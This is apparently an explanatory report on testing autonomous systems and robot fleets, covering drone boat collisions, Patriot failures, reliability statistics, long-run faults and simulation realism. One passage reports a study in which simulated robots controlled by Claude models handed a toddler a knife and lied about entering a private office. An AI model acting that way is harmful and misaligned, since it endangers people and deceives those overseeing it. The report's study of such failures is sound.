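In August 2025, Reuters reported that drone boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had collided in a US Navy trial off California the previous month. One boat stalled unexpectedly. While staff were trying to fix a software fault, the other boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water.

In a separate trial some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water.

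A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause suggests officials were concerned about the software, but it does not show that L3Harris caused either accident.

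This account leaves out most of what a tester would want to know. It does not establish why the first boat stalled, whether the second detected it, what the human error was, or whether anyone tried to stop the second boat. Those details determine which test would have found the problem:

- If the second boat could not detect or avoid any stationary object, a test with one boat and a large buoy would have been enough.
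- If it relied on the first boat to report its position, and the reports stopped when that boat's software failed, the buoy test could have passed. Only a test with both makers' systems would have shown the fault.
- If the staff could have stopped the second boat but were busy with the first, the test also needed the staff.

Operators would have had little time to react in the third case. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If operators take 20 seconds to notice a stall and halt the other boats, any boat less than about 300 metres behind will have reached the stalled one. The sensible procedure is to stop every nearby boat before diagnosing the fault. A virtual test could check whether operators follow this procedure when several alarms sound at once.

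A simulation could easily omit the towing accident, because a team preparing for battle might never think to model the journey home. A joint test of drone boats should include launching, towing, refuelling and recovery, when people are close to the machines and may assume they are switched off. A basic pass condition would be that no boat can start its engine while under tow, whichever program sends the command.

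The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in another Navy exercise off California that May, and that sailors had warned of possible loss of life. The report concerned Anduril, another supplier of autonomy software, which described such failures as a normal part of developing weapons. That defence is reasonable if trials keep people out of danger and developers fix the faults that emerge.

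### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in accidents unrelated to the Patriot clock error of 1991. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar, apparently mistaking it for an enemy radar, but nobody was hurt.

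The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings in 2005. It described three weaknesses:

1. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. A ground unit sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.
2. Patriot batteries had too little information from other units. Military planners tended to assume that radars, aircraft and command posts shared what they saw, but a battery could be very much alone.
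3. Patriot's largely automatic way of working was a poor match for the conditions. The Army had trained crews to trust its software, which suits a heavy missile attack but leaves little time to question a mistake.

These weaknesses combined in the Tornado case. According to the British inquiry, Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so it did not send a reply that could have corrected the mistake. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, which limited its contact with headquarters and other units. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

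Any one of several changes could have prevented the shooting, such as a working transponder, a better link to headquarters or a crew with more reason to doubt the display. Testing Patriot against simulated missiles would have tested none of these factors. It would have shown that the system could detect missiles and fire quickly, as it could on the night of the accident.

The number of friendly aircraft mattered too. The board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a mistaken shot, the expected number of mistaken shots would be two. A realistic operational environment for an air defence system therefore has to include realistic numbers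 of friendly aircraft as well as the enemy.

A supervised Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from senior review under the current Department of Defense directive. It would still need realistic testing, but the directive does not say which friendly systems the tests must include. Testers could therefore satisfy its wording with a simulation that contains many missiles but few friendly aircraft, such as Tornados.

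### What live trials find and what they miss

Live trials are useful because they include things nobody put into a model. In the Navy trials, these included a tow line, a support crew and a break in communication between different companies' software. A simulation that assumed every command arrived would have missed the break, however many times it ran. It is far better to find such faults in a trial than in a war, and the July collision apparently damaged equipment but killed no one.

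But live trials are expensive, so there are never many. Reuters put the price of an autonomous speedboat at up to a few million dollars, and a trial also needs crews, support vessels and a stretch of sea clear of other traffic. If a fault between two makers' boats appears in one of every 50 joint runs on average, ten live runs have an 18 percent chance of showing it, and it would take 149 runs to reach 95 percent. With three makers there are three pairs to test, and each software update may require testing them again.

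Developers could do much of this work on shore. Both accidents reportedly involved communication between onboard and outside software, which can be tested with hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Developers could cut each link in turn, restart each program at a bad moment and check that the other simulated boats stop. They could do the hundreds of runs this requires without using any real boats. The Navy could then use its time at sea to test radar, radio range, the effects of waves and how people perform under pressure.

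Developers should also use the simulation to reproduce each fault found at sea. After a collision like the one in July, they could run both makers' software together, check that the simulated boats collide too, and vary the distance, speed and timing to see how often it happens. If the simulated boats never collide, the model is missing something that contributed to the real collision.

This testing helps only if people act on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that the military had seen the weakness in aircraft identification in many training exercises before 2003, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to document emergent behaviour and use the problems they find to plan later tests, but it doesn't set a level of emergent behaviour at which a system fails.

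## How long the tests must run

If a fault in how two makers' drone boats work together appears in one joint run in 50, testers need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But no number of one-hour runs will reveal a fault that takes two days to develop. Testers therefore have to choose both the total amount of testing, which determines how rare a random failure they are likely to catch, and the length of the longest run, which determines whether a slow failure has time to appear.

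### The rule of three

Suppose a group of robots jams at random, λ times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for n hours without a jam is e^(−λn). If testers see no jam in n hours, they can work out how high λ would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If a test runs for n hours without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 hours without a jam, for example, the rate is probably below one per 100 hours. The same rule works for miles, flights or encounters. If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

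Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, they would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

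Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

Driving 275 million miles now looks feasible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million a week, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, so it would have passed 275 million in early July.

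Passing that total is not enough for Kalra and Paddock's demonstration, because their figure assumes no deaths and Waymo's published table does not list deaths separately from serious injuries. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The evidence on more frequent events is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

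### Counting fleets instead of cars

Those 271 million miles include the San Francisco blackout, when hundreds of Waymos stopped on the same evening. The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but the stops that evening had a common cause. For failures of a whole fleet, the blackout counts as one trial, however many cars the fleet has.

Suppose a city wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than one blackout in ten will lead to a jam. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to get through 30 blackouts without a jam. No city will have that many large blackouts in a reasonable time, but a developer could simulate 30 in a day, varying the time, the district and the traffic.

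A company with 50 robots in one hospital gains 50 robot-hours of experience every hour, but only one hour of experience with the group as a whole. To show that the whole group jams less than once a year, the company would need three years without such a jam, or an equivalent amount of simulation.

### What happens when the software changes

The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate is constant, the software does not change and the test conditions are representative of use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely meets these conditions. They would restart the count after any software change unless the developer can justify keeping the old results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires testing the same software version that the reliability claim covers.

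If Waymo released new robotaxi software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would only show that the death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. A single version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Waymo approves each release by assessing it against its own safety framework, not by accumulated mileage, and uses the road results as a later check.

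The count restarts even when the change only fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system, with these results:

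| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

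Daniels and Tudor go further and question whether software failures are random at all, since a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. The usual reply is that nobody knows when they will recur. This is a good reply when a failure depends on chance timing, as in the seat reservation system, but a poor one for failures that build up over time, because their chance of occurring varies from hour to hour.

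### What earlier evidence can save

Developers usually have some evidence of safety before road testing begins, for example from checks on a simple backup system that stops the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, account for this evidence using conservative Bayesian inference. The method starts with a limited belief about safety that developers can defend, then assumes the worst about everything the belief leaves open.

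Suppose developers are 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 percent is the chance that the car's death rate is just above that of human drivers. The odds that the car is safe enough are then 9 to 1 before the test drive. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, so the test drive must multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1.

The much safer car would almost certainly complete n miles without a death, while the other car would do so with probability e^(−0.0000000109n). After about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, the much safer car is 2.1 times as likely to have had no deaths. If the developers start only 10 percent sure that their car is the much safer one, it takes 476 million miles to raise the odds from 1:9 to 19:1.

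The reduction in testing is therefore only as justified as the initial 90 percent confidence. In this calculation, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than people, because the initial belief gives no basis for such a claim. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of Zhao's co-authors accepts more generally that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

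The same method can carry evidence over to a new version. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs the following:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. The calculation's only evidence about the new version is its comparison with the old one, which in the worst case leaves 70 percent initial confidence in the new version's safety.

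A change of surroundings raises a similar problem, because tests in the old setting only partly count in the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If assessors are 90 percent confident that the car performs no worse in summer, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less.

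The claim that a new version is "no worse" than the old one is also harder to justify for a group than for one machine. For example, the corridor robots' rule for backing out works with a slower partner but not between identical copies. A developer who wants to reuse old joint tests needs evidence of how the new version behaves alongside the other systems.

Old records may also lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. Their example is a safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. For a joint test, the record should at least distinguish a deadlock from a livelock and list the machines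 involved.

### The Patriot clock error

A Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud missile on 25 February 1991, and the Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, traces the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran.

Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software converted that number to seconds, but the computer could store only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision. The error came to about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth of a second since the computer started. It moved the "range gate", the area where the radar looked for the missile:

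| Time since restart | Clock error | Shift in range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the shift was large enough for the radar to search in the wrong place and lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

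A thousand one-hour tests would not have revealed this, because the clock starts from zero each time and the shift never exceeds seven metres. Those tests total ten times the hours that the Dhahran battery had been running. With no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three per 1,000 hours, although every battery with this software would lose track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running. A single day-long run with a simulated Scud at the end would have shown the fault.

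The Army could have predicted the failure from an even shorter run. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach that level after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They assumed that other crews ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time, because engineers had designed Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site.

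The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army later ran an endurance test to check for other problems caused by running for a long time.

### Other failures that build up

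The Patriot error arose within one machine, but clocks can also cause trouble between machines. Suppose each delivery robot's clock loses two seconds a day. If two robots start together, their clocks will always match, however long the test lasts. But if a technician restarts one after 30 days, their clocks will differ by a minute, and both may try to use the same corridor at once, even though the schedule gave them separate times. A joint test should therefore run for a long time and include restarting machines at different times.

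Several other changes are too slow for a short test to show. The figures here are invented:

- **Battery wear.** Twenty robots each work for five hours and then charge for one, so they occupy 3.3 of a hospital's four chargers on average. If worn batteries last only three hours but still take an hour to charge, the robots need five chargers and a queue forms.
- **Backlogs.** A fleet can complete 100 jobs an hour but receives 101. After an hour, the one extra job looks like chance, but after a week there are 168.
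- **Map drift.** Staff gradually move beds and trolleys until a robot's stored map no longer matches the ward. Its route becomes less predictable to the others.
- **Learning.** One fleet learns to avoid a busy corridor, a second fleet learns to use the empty space, and the first then has to learn again.

Some faults appear only at a certain count or date. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works correctly 65,535 times, then fails the next time because its counter has returned to zero. Another program cannot handle 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for almost four years, or 35,040 hours, before it fails. They argue that running a million copies for an hour is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

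Developers can find such faults without waiting four years by setting the simulated date to 28 February, starting the counter at 65,000, or giving the robots worn batteries and a week's backlog. This works only for kinds of ageing that developers have thought of, so a few uninterrupted long runs are still necessary.

### Robots left running for weeks

The STRANDS project provides the best evidence here on what stops robots in long trials. Its robots patrolled offices and helped in a care home in four deployments that lasted 104 days in total. The team restarted its count of days in operation whenever a robot had an unrecoverable failure or needed unplanned help from an expert (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016, *The STRANDS Project*). In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days and managed seven, mostly because software components crashed or deadlocked. In 2015 it aimed for 30 days and reached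 28, when the motors stopped responding to commands.

Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of faults in hardware or third-party software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. Problems that year involved USB drivers, power cables and the network, which a simulation of the robot's navigation would probably leave out.

Hawes and colleagues contrast their robots with the CoBots, four robots that completed 3,199 runs over three years, averaging 23 minutes each. The CoBots travelled much farther, 1,006 kilometres compared with 116, but could not charge themselves, so even a very long run would have lasted hours rather than days. Their many short runs were useful for testing navigation along different routes, but could not reveal a fault that takes a week to develop.

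Some faults appear only after hours or weeks of operation. *AutoEval* (2025) tested robot arms around the clock, and the motors overheated, so the researchers added a 20-minute pause every six hours. The one-hour continuous runs in *Habilis-β* (2026) can show a robot drifting or getting stuck repeatedly, but they are much shorter than the six hours between *AutoEval*'s pauses. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two robots at a university front desk whose gesture software developed a rare recurring defect only after a few weeks. This is a single anecdote, but an afternoon's trial would miss that kind of fault.

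Automatic repairs can make a robot run longer while hiding a growing problem. In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) report that their guide robot patrolled 66.6 kilometres during a 16-day trial, with a monitoring system that restored failed components. Automatic recovery is useful in service, but each restart may also clear a clock error or a full memory. Testers should record every restart and turn off automatic restarts for some runs.

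Running many robots at once can reveal differences between them that a month with one robot could not. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that made 9,834 attempts at their tasks, with 30 faults on 22 of the robots. Some robots succeeded in most attempts, while others failed in most. Battery aging still takes a long test to observe, however many robots are running.

These long trials mostly tested single robots, or several working side by side. They give little evidence about what happens when robots from different makers share a building for months.

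### Which unit matters in each case

Hours are a useful measure of some joint tests but not others:

| Case | What the test needs enough of | A test that could show the failure | A test that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm with a broken robot | Time after the fault | Ten robots for half an hour | A thousand runs of 200 seconds |
| Adaptive cruise control | Vehicles in a line | Ten followers for a few minutes | One follower for a thousand hours |
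| Aircraft collision avoidance | Varied encounters | Millions of 70-second encounters, or a directed search | A few thousand ordinary encounters |
| Hospital robots | Charging cycles | Several days with the real number of chargers | An hour with full batteries |
| Robotaxis in a blackout | Hours into the emergency, with the whole fleet | Hundreds of cars from noon until the streets are clear | Eighty cars for any length of time |
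| Patriot clock | Hours since restart | One run of a day | A thousand runs of an hour |
| Ageing equipment | Months of service | A long trial, or a simulation that starts with worn parts | A week with new robots |

Some cases need more than one of these. In San Francisco, requests for help surged about five hours into the blackout, so a simulation of the whole fleet that covered only the first four hours could have missed the backlog.

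### Choosing a run length and a stopping point

The longest run should cover the longest time people might leave the robots on without a restart, even if the manual expects them to restart sooner. Suppose a hospital plans to restart its robots every Sunday. Staff will sometimes forget, so two weeks is a sensible minimum. Testers should record anything that could build up, such as clock differences, waiting jobs and memory use. If any of these is still growing at the end, they should extend the run or calculate when it will reach a harmful level, as the Army could have done with the Israeli data.

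The number of runs then follows from the failure rate the hospital can accept. If it will accept one jam of the whole group every two years, or 104 weeks, the rule of three requires 312 simulated weeks without a jam, which is 156 two-week runs. If all the runs go in parallel at ten times normal speed, they finish in about a day and a half. The result limits the jam rate only for the simulated conditions, so the runs need realistic variation in demand, timing and faults.

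The testers should set the number of runs before they start, because a team that can stop whenever it likes may stop just after a good result. They could also decide in advance to allow one jam, which would raise the total to about 247 runs. If they fix the software after a jam, they should restart the count, so it makes sense to find the common faults first in trials that use fewer resources.

No general safety standard appears to set the length of a joint test. The closest is a table in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. As Daniels and Tudor describe, it lists how many hours existing software should have run without failure, up to 3 billion hours for the highest safety level at 95 percent confidence. That figure comes from applying the rule of three to a limit of one dangerous failure per billion hours. But the table is in an informative annex, so it is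 not a requirement, and it gives total hours, which a developer could in principle accumulate in one-hour runs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on such reliability predictions because its writers lacked confidence in the available methods. A hospital that wants a two-week run would have to specify it in the purchase contract.

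## Where simulation differs from the place of deployment

A hospital that simulates 156 fortnights without a jam has good evidence about the simulated hospital. Whether the real one will also run smoothly depends on the size of the reality gap. The gap has four main sources, and testers find each of them in a different way:

| Source of the difference | Example in the hospital | How testers can find it |
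|---|---|---|
| Physics and sensors | A robot takes longer to stop on a wet floor than the model predicts | Measure the real robot |
| Behaviour of people and other machines | Simulated nurses always step aside | Compare them with recordings from the ward |
| Systems left out of the model | Nobody modelled the visitors who hold the lift doors open | Investigate whatever the model cannot explain |
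| Faults in the simulator | The same test passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday | Repeat the test without changing anything |

### Why developers distrust simulators

For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions, then excluded two whose own work did not involve robots. The remaining ten all knew the theoretical benefits of simulation, but few used it for testing. Only one, at a multinational working on autonomous vehicles, used it to some extent for automated tests. The technology chief of a startup called simulation the best way to test certain modules, but said the company tested in the real world instead.

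Afzal and colleagues point out that robots have noisy sensors and unreliable hardware, that small differences in timing affect them, and that their correct behaviour is often hard to define precisely. A simulator has to reproduce or simplify all this, while a field trial includes it automatically. One of the engineers ran field trials once or twice a week.

Ten interviews from around 2020 cannot show how common this distrust is. In a later survey of 82 robotics developers by some of the same researchers, most used simulation for testing. They complained about the gap between simulation and reality, results they could not reproduce, the computing that simulation requires, and the work of building the models. The distrust may also be excessive, since Afzal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that developers could have reproduced many real robot bugs in simulation.

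### Physics and sensors

Researchers can measure errors in physics and sensing by running the same test in two simulators. In 2021, Borg and colleagues did this with a car's pedestrian detection system, using the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search program found dangerous situations in both. But when the researchers ran identical scenarios in the two simulators, the cars and pedestrians moved differently, and the tests revealed different safety violations.

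*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that developers usually cannot reproduce one simulator's results in another, such as the conditions that cause a failure. In its example, a lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators and followed a noticeably different path in each.

If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Simulators that agree may share the same mistake. *Simulator Ensembles* proposes combining several simulators, which should filter out failures caused by one simulator's quirks. However, testers could also dismiss a real failure because only the most accurate simulator reproduced it.

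Borg and colleagues also recommended pass conditions that depend less on a simulator's internal details. For the corridor robots, "both reach their goals within two minutes" is a better condition than "they pass at least 31 centimetres apart", because a small error in the wheel model could change whether they keep that distance without affecting whether they arrive in time.

Small physical errors matter more when machines react to one another. In the eight-car cruise control test, for example, a model fitted to pairs of cars underestimated how much the last car would slow down.

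### How realistic simulated road users are

Closed-loop simulation needs road users that react, and Waymo runs a public contest to measure how realistic they are. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) introduced the contest in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* and defined realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a good simulator should produce unusual driving about as often as people do.

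Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains how entries are scored. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and their model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program then uses those versions to calculate how likely the real recording is. For example, if three-quarters of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same narrow band as its real speed, the real speed gets a likelihood of 0.75. The program does the same for features such as acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road, and takes a weighted average.

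Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list scores under the 2025 rules:

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.399 |
| CNeVA, the researchers' own adjustable model | 0.715 |
| TrajTok | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1, the highest-scoring model listed | 0.786 |
| The real recording itself | 0.833 |

Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges*, the leaderboards are still open. An older kind of simulator, in which programmed rules control each car, does less well than the learned models. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a widely used simulator of this kind, a score of 0.653 under the 2024 rules. But SUMO needs far less computing power, which is a major advantage for a test with hundreds of vehicles.

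The best model covers 89 percent of the distance between the constant-speed cars and the real recording. It would be a mistake to call it 89 percent realistic. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse, a researcher who works on simulated drivers, took the scoring apart and found several problems:

- **Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score.** Each counts only once per simulated future. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures cut a perfect copy's score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single future barely changed it.
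- **The recordings contain errors.** About 4 percent of the recorded paths include a collision and 16 percent leave the road, almost certainly because of labelling mistakes. Cornelisse tested a driver that copied the recordings exactly but without these events. It scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.
- **Timing does not count.** The program pools all the moments in a future. A car that waits two seconds and then drives for six can get the same score as one that drives for six seconds and then waits for two.

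Timing is the most serious omission for joint tests. The two corridor robots block each other only if they enter at about the same time, and whether four cars get stuck at a four-way stop depends on when each arrives.

The realism score is also a poor guide to safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks than the other models.

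*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 4.7 and 5.5 percent for two models that scored about 0.76. If the lower rate applies to each car in each eight-second scene, a simulated car would collide about once every three minutes. Some of these collisions may reproduce the labelling errors, but developers still could not run such cars for hours to see whether a jam forms.

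Wang and colleagues also explain why simulated cars sometimes stop for no apparent reason. The training data come from sensors on one car, which miss some of what other drivers see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle those sensors did not detect, the data show a car braking on an empty road, and a model trained on the data may learn to do the same. The researchers added a program that evaluates each possible action using the complete simulated scene. This cut collisions by 31 percent and traffic violations by 33 percent without retraining the original model.

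A simulated car that brakes without cause is a particular problem when testers are looking for group failures, because it can start a wave or a jam that real drivers would not. CNeVA lets testers create difficult situations by adjusting how much weight simulated drivers give to things like speed and safety. An early version had a related fault, in which 76 percent of the cars stalled when the researchers set it to produce lower speeds. If they had checked only whether the model followed the speed setting, the test would have looked like a success, but they noticed the fault because they also tracked how many cars were stationary.

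The contest's eight-second simulations are also very short, and they leave out any road user who arrives after the start, so a model never has to deal with traffic building up. Longer simulations have the same problem if nobody new enters. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that traffic in such simulations thins out, which leaves fewer chances to collide and inflates the safety scores. In a simulation of the San Francisco blackout built this way, the streets would gradually empty when the robotaxis should be blocking them.

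### Systems left out of the test

Results can change considerably when a test includes more of the real task. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study published by Anthropic in December 2026, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five of the company's Claude AI models in six everyday scenarios. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

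A written scenario usually states the important facts, such as that the object is a knife and the person is a toddler. A model controlling a robot has to work these out itself. A text test leaves out this step, where many things can go wrong, so it would not reveal those errors however many times it was run.

In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so misunderstanding does not explain everything. The text scenarios had given little sign of this dishonesty either.

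Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30 in 100 is not an estimate of how often a household robot would hand a toddler a knife. They tested one robot at a time, and only in simulation, so the study provides no evidence about groups of robots or about the gap between a simulated home and a real one. It is useful here because the models and the situations stayed the same while the test setting changed, which makes the setting the most likely cause of the difference.

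A simulation can also omit distant people or services, such as the remote assistants whose queue delayed the robotaxis in San Francisco. Omissions are harder to correct than inaccurate models, and a simple example with invented figures shows why.

A simulated hospital robot makes a delivery in four minutes, spending three driving and one riding the lift. Real deliveries average five minutes because the simulation leaves out visitors, who fill the lifts for six hours a day and make each robot wait four minutes. Robots don't wait during the other 18 hours, so the average wait is one minute.

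The developers see that the simulation is a minute too fast. Since it contains no visitors, they conclude that the real robots drive more slowly than expected, and they lengthen the driving time to four minutes. The averages now match, but the model is wrong all day:

| Time of day | Real delivery | Simulation before the change | Simulation after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting hours | 8 min | 4 min | 5 min |
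| Other times | 4 min | 4 min | 5 min |
| Average | 5 min | 4 min | 5 min |

Before the change, the simulation was at least right for 18 hours a day. If the wrong driving speed had been the only problem, the developers could have measured a real robot and corrected the speed. They could also have tried several speeds to see how much the difference mattered, as researchers did with lift times when they simulated robots and porters sharing lifts. But they could not vary the number of visitors, because the model had no parameter for it.

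Leaving a system out of the simulation may also make no difference until something unusual happens. A fleet simulation without remote assistants could match ordinary robotaxi traffic for months, because the cars normally spend little time waiting for the assistants' answers. Good agreement with field data would then make the developers more confident in a model that wrongly predicts what happens in a blackout.

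Comparing averages is therefore not enough. The developers would have learned about the visitors if they had compared deliveries hour by hour or asked a porter why the robots were late. They should also list everything they chose to leave out and why, so that someone who works in the building can quickly correct assumptions such as "lifts are never full".

### When the same test gives different results

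Even a perfect model of the hospital can give misleading results if the program that runs it is unreliable. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini and colleagues looked for flaky tests in two widely used open-source driving simulators, using five test set-ups. They found that flaky results were common and could significantly affect automated searches for failures, because each result affects which test the search runs next.

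Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1 to 5 percent, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers left these tests out of their data.
- Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the open-source simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

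The simulators and definitions differ, so neither figure applies to driving simulators in general. Developers have to measure their own.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why the same simulated test can give different results. Physics calculations or rendered images may vary slightly from run to run, and programs running at the same time may finish in a different order. The system being tested can also behave randomly. In one of the paper's examples, a program uses a randomized search to assign lifts to passengers, so it can respond differently to identical calls even if the simulator is repeatable.

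Flaky results are especially a problem when testers are looking for rare group failures. If two makers' drone boats have a fault that makes them collide in one of every 50 joint runs, testers should expect about three collisions in 149 runs. They should also expect about three if the boats are safe but the simulator wrongly reports a collision in one of every 50 runs, so they can't tell from the count alone whether the fault is in the boats or the simulator.

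Making every run identical would remove the false alarms, but 149 identical runs provide no more evidence than one. Testers can instead vary the runs in a way they can repeat. Simulators usually generate random events from a starting number called a seed, so giving each run a different seed varies the timing and the faults. Testers record each seed and, if a run ends in a collision, repeat the run with the same seed. They can investigate the collision if it happens again, but if it disappears, that suggests uncontrolled randomness in the simulator or the boats' software.

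Testers should not simply delete runs they cannot repeat. A tester might easily have dismissed the seat reservation system's occasional stoppages as flaky results.

### Rebuilding real runs in simulation

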